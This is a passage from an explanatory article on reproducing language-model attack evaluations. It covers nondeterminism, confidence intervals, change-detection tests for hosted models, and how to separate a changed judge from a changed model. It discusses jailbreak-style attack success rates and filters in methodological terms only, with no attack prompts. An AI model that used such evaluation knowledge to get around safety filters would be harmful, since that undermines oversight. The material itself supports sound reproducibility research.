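One of the five papers, by Zhou and colleagues, tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Angermeir and colleagues reran eight of the prompt designs with GPT-3.5. About two-thirds of the published values fell inside the intervals, but some of the intervals were very wide. With one prompt design, precision (the share of flagged code that was really vulnerable) ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs. Zhou and colleagues had reported 75.2%, but any value from about 53% to 81% would have counted as reproduced, so precision this unstable is easy to reproduce but gives readers very little information.

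The other security task came from an earlier paper led by Siddiq. Models wrote regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, and the evaluation checked whether the patterns were correct and safe. Some patterns take so long to run on certain inputs that an attacker can make a website unavailable by sending it such an input. Of the five values that matched, four measured this vulnerability. One of them was 0.28 in the paper and between 0.25 and 0.45 in the reruns.

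The artifact lacked the code that evaluated the patterns, so Angermeir and colleagues reconstructed it from the documentation. They were also using a different model snapshot, so they couldn't tell whether the snapshot or a difference in scoring had changed the other 21 values. A team that reruns an attack study without the original judge will have the same problem.

### Badges a year later

Eighteen of the 85 papers had an ACM badge. Angermeir and colleagues count 16 with the "reusable" badge, although their figures for the two conferences add up to 15. About half of these no longer deserved it a year later. Four of the artifacts were incomplete, three didn't work and one had inadequate instructions. Most of the artifacts they looked at seemed unchanged since 2024, so either the evaluators had missed the problems or the surrounding software had changed.

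Siddiq and colleagues similarly found that badges on the 640 papers they studied often signal that an artifact is present but don't consistently guarantee that it runs or lasts. A second team should therefore allow time for repairs even if the paper has every badge.

### Why attack studies may turn out differently

The Angermeir figures cover one provider and a few conference tracks, and none of the five reproduced studies involved attacking a model. OpenAI has good reason to make its models more resistant to attackers but no reason to make them worse at tasks like parsing log files, so attack success rates should fall over time more often than they rise, even if the original work was perfect. Attacks are also harder to score, because a judge must interpret the response to decide whether an attack succeeded, while a program can check whether translated code runs. Differences in filters and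 access tiers can also affect attack results, though they hardly matter when the task is to summarise code.

The ordinary obstacles to rerunning an evaluation still apply. A missing script prevents a rerun in any field, and Olszewski and colleagues found many of the same obstacles in security artifacts.

In the cases described earlier, success rates often dropped when researchers repeated attack tests on hosted models, though one GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot was easier to attack than its predecessor. Each team was repeating its own test, so these cases provide little evidence of how often outsiders can reproduce a published attack.

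### Why identical requests give different answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving program normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is why the invented evaluation sends each prompt five times. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

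The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Rounding alone wouldn't cause variation if the computer always added numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results. But a server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change the answer to the same prompt. According to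 *LLM-42* (2026), small rounding differences propagate through the model's layers and from one token to the next.

Small numerical differences between runs change the text only when the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that the effect is still big enough to invalidate benchmark results that don't account for it. In an attack evaluation, a near tie probably matters most at the start of the answer, where one token may begin a refusal and the other may begin to comply.

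Results from locally run models vary too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across the set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. Reasoning models varied more than others, and their two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities. A second team with a different GPU may therefore get a slightly different local result without making a mistake. If the original team used 32-bit numbers and the second team has enough memory, it should use them too. Changing the precision would change the experiment.

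Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling. Numerical differences remain unless the provider runs software whose results don't depend on the batch, and customers can't impose that.

The invented evaluation used a temperature of 1.0, where numerical effects matter less. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these effects can still significantly change the text, mainly by shifting token probabilities that lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and that they are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1. But in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) consider sampling by far the larger source of variation whenever the temperature is above zero. The second team can therefore attribute most of the variation between runs to random sampling and calculate how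 much to expect.

### Calculating whether the fall is more than chance

The size of the chance variation depends on what the team wants to know. Let p₁ = 0.12 and p₂ = 0.09 be the two rates, each from n = 1,000 responses. If every response were independent of the others, the variance of the difference would be

V = p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n = 0.0001056 + 0.0000819 = 0.0001875.

The square root is 1.37 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.7 points, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from 0.3 to 5.7 points.

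The responses aren't independent, however, because some prompts work much better than others. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how similar responses to the same prompt are, and equals the share of the variance in individual responses that comes from differences between prompts. If 12% of all responses succeed and ρ is 0.5, then after one response to a prompt succeeds, another response to the same prompt has a 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 56% chance of succeeding.

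The variance of each rate then has two parts. One comes from which 200 prompts the team happened to choose, and the other comes from which answers the model happened to give:

ρp(1 − p)/200 + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/1,000.

When a rerun uses the same prompts, the choice of prompts can't cause a difference between the two runs, so the only chance variation left is in the answers. Adding the variance from the answers in both runs gives (1 − ρ)V = 0.00009375, so the margin of error is 1.9 points and the interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points.

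If each team had drawn its own 200 prompts from the same large pool, both parts of the variance would count. For the two runs together, they would add up to (1 + 4ρ)V, or 3V, where 4 is the number of responses per prompt minus one. The margin would grow to 4.6 points, and the interval would run from −1.6 to 7.6.

| Assumption | 95% interval for the fall, in points | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
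| All responses are independent | 0.3 to 5.7 | Has the rate for this kind of prompt changed, if every response came from its own randomly chosen prompt? |
| Same 200 prompts, ρ = 0.5 | 1.1 to 4.9 | Has the rate changed on these particular prompts? |
| New prompts for each run, ρ = 0.5 | −1.6 to 7.6 | Has the rate for this kind of prompt changed, judging from two separate sets of 200? |

The second team reused the prompts, so the interval from 1.1 to 4.9 is the right one for its rerun. This interval excludes zero, so random variation in the answers probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 12.0% to 9.0%. A team that found the same two rates in a replication with its own prompts would have to use the interval from −1.6 to 7.6, and couldn't rule out that its prompts were less effective.

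The interval that assumes independent responses is wrong for both teams because each sent 200 prompts five times. If each team sent 1,000 different prompts once instead, that interval would be correct, and the margin would be 2.7 points instead of 4.6 at the same price.

A second team can also reuse the old prompts to draw a conclusion about similar ones. It would calculate the change in success rate for each of the 200 prompts, then divide the standard deviation of those changes by √200 to get the standard error. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8. This method also avoids guessing ρ, but it requires the number of successes for every prompt in both runs, which is a good reason for the first team to publish those numbers.

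At temperature zero, the five answers to each prompt are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1. Repeating the prompts then adds almost no information, and the team effectively has 200 responses per run. With new prompts, the interval would widen to about −3.0 to 9.0.

The second team can answer the question about the same prompts with the method that Angermeir and colleagues used. If the team repeated its whole rerun 30 times and averaged 9.0%, the middle 95% of its runs should lie between about 7.7% and 10.3%, so the published 12.0% would count as unlikely. Spreading the runs over several days is better than doing them all in one afternoon because server load varies.

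### Testing whether the service has changed

A drop larger than chance would explain could still have several causes, including a change the provider didn't announce. Researchers check for such a change by comparing the distribution of answers before and after it may have happened, because individual answers vary even when nothing has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text. It takes an old and a new set of responses to the same prompts, lines up pairs of responses to each prompt, and counts the positions at which they match. If k is that count, the test calculates

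average k between two old responses + average k between two new responses − 2 × average k between an old and a new response.

If nothing has changed, an old and a new response should match about as often as two responses from the same set, so the result should be near zero. The researchers can see how large it gets by chance by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels among the responses many times and recalculating it each time.

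In simulations with about ten responses for each of 25 prompts, the test detected alterations such as quantization and added watermarks with a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, and its services passed every test, but the paper discloses the connection and publishes the data.

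A team can produce reference answers from an open-weight model at any time, but for an API-hosted model it needs answers from the original period. In the invented evaluation, the first team saved 1,000 full responses, so the second team can compare them with its own 1,000 without querying the model again. It could not do this if the first team had saved only the labels.

Two later methods are cheaper but need preparation before the model changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little, so the method compares their averages. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

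Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints this way and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some of the first real evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise about snapshots, although the method is designed to ignore small shifts. They flagged a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, which is another reason to record the reseller. The companies that answered the researchers' questions said they couldn't share details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities.

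Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, got around this limit by looking for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. Even at temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model shifts how often each appears. The numerical variation that complicates reruns is therefore useful here. The researchers find these prompts by sending very short texts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

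Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirms one of them, when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In a wider search, 22% of endpoints had no usable prompts, and the method failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues selected cheap endpoints, so the expensive models that security researchers most want to test may behave differently.

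None of these tests can identify what changed, and they can also miss changes or raise false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test by Gao and colleagues had less than 20% power to detect quantization in smaller models, far worse than in the original simulations. When a substitute model answered a fifth of the requests, the test did little better than chance. A result of "no change" is therefore weak evidence that the service stayed the same. The test could also report a difference when two companies ran the same model on different software.

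A test that uses harmless prompts, such as the letter "x", can miss a change to the provider's filter, because a filter that screens dangerous requests will normally let those prompts through. The second team should therefore compare the number of blocked requests in the two runs before doing any statistics. The first team recorded 40 blocked requests and 120 successes from the 960 that were answered, a rate of 12.5%. If the second team found 280 blocked requests, its 90 successes would come from 720 answered requests, which is also 12.5%. The obvious explanation would be a stricter filter in front of an unchanged model.

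Running a distribution test on both harmless and hostile prompts helps separate these cases. If the answers to both have changed, the provider has probably replaced or retrained the model. If only the answers to hostile prompts have changed, a repair or a new filter is more likely, though additional safety training can also change the answers to harmless prompts.

### Separating a changed judge from a changed model

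The first team's judge may have been a hosted model that the provider has since updated, or the second team may have preferred a newer one. In either case, the fall from 120 to 90 mixes two changes. The team can separate them by scoring both sets of outputs with both judges. Suppose it gets these numbers of successes:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 120 | 108 |
| New outputs | 101 | 90 |

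The old judge counts 19 fewer successes in the new outputs than in the old ones, and the new judge counts 18 fewer. Compared with the old judge, the new judge counts 12 fewer successes in the old outputs and 11 fewer in the new ones. So the tested model, or something else about the new run, accounts for 18 or 19 of the 30 lost successes, and the change of judge accounts for the rest.

With the old judge throughout, the rate fell from 12.0% to 10.1%. For the same prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for that fall is roughly −0.04 to 3.8 points, so the team can no longer rule out chance. The result is similar with the new judge throughout.

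If the table had shown 90 for the old outputs under the new judge and 120 for the new outputs under the old judge, the whole fall would have come from the judge. If those two numbers had been swapped, it would all have come from the new outputs.

If the old judge no longer exists, the team can't use it to score the new outputs and get the 101. It can still have the new judge score the old outputs. Comparing 108 with 90 then measures the change in the outputs, because the same judge produced both figures.

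The two judges sometimes disagree about the size of the change. If the old judge's labels show 30 fewer successes and the new judge's show no change, one of them is probably mislabeling one version's responses, for example because the newer model gives a polite warning before it complies. People then need to read a random sample of the responses on which the judges disagree. It also helps to have the same judge label one set of outputs twice, because a judge that is a language model can label the same output differently between runs.

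### Matching the results to a cause

A different result can have several causes at once, as the judge example shows, and some patterns fit more than one cause. The table below lists the most likely cause of each pattern and the evidence that would support it.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation and the local rerun match, and the interval for the API difference includes zero | Chance | More runs, spread over several days |
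| The local rerun matches, but the API rate differs under both judges and answers to harmless prompts have changed too | Changed model | A new fingerprint, a redirected model name or an entry in the provider's log |
| The API rate falls sharply or blocked requests rise, while answers to harmless prompts look the same | Repaired weakness or stricter filter | A statement from the provider, or outputs collected just before and after the repair |
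| The new judge gives the old outputs a different rate, and either judge used throughout finds little change between old and new outputs | Changed judge | Human labels for the responses on which the judges disagree |
| The local rerun differs as well, although the judge still gives the old outputs their old scores | Set-up error in the rerun | Matching token counts, templates and system prompts against the original log |
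| Recomputation doesn't give the published rate, or human readers reject many of the original labels | Error in the original scoring or arithmetic | The first team's code and its list of excluded responses |
| Everything else matches and the service shows no sign of change, but the API rate on the same snapshot still differs by more than chance | Unrecorded setting or error in the original API run, or a change that the tests missed | The first team's request log, or another rerun by a third team |
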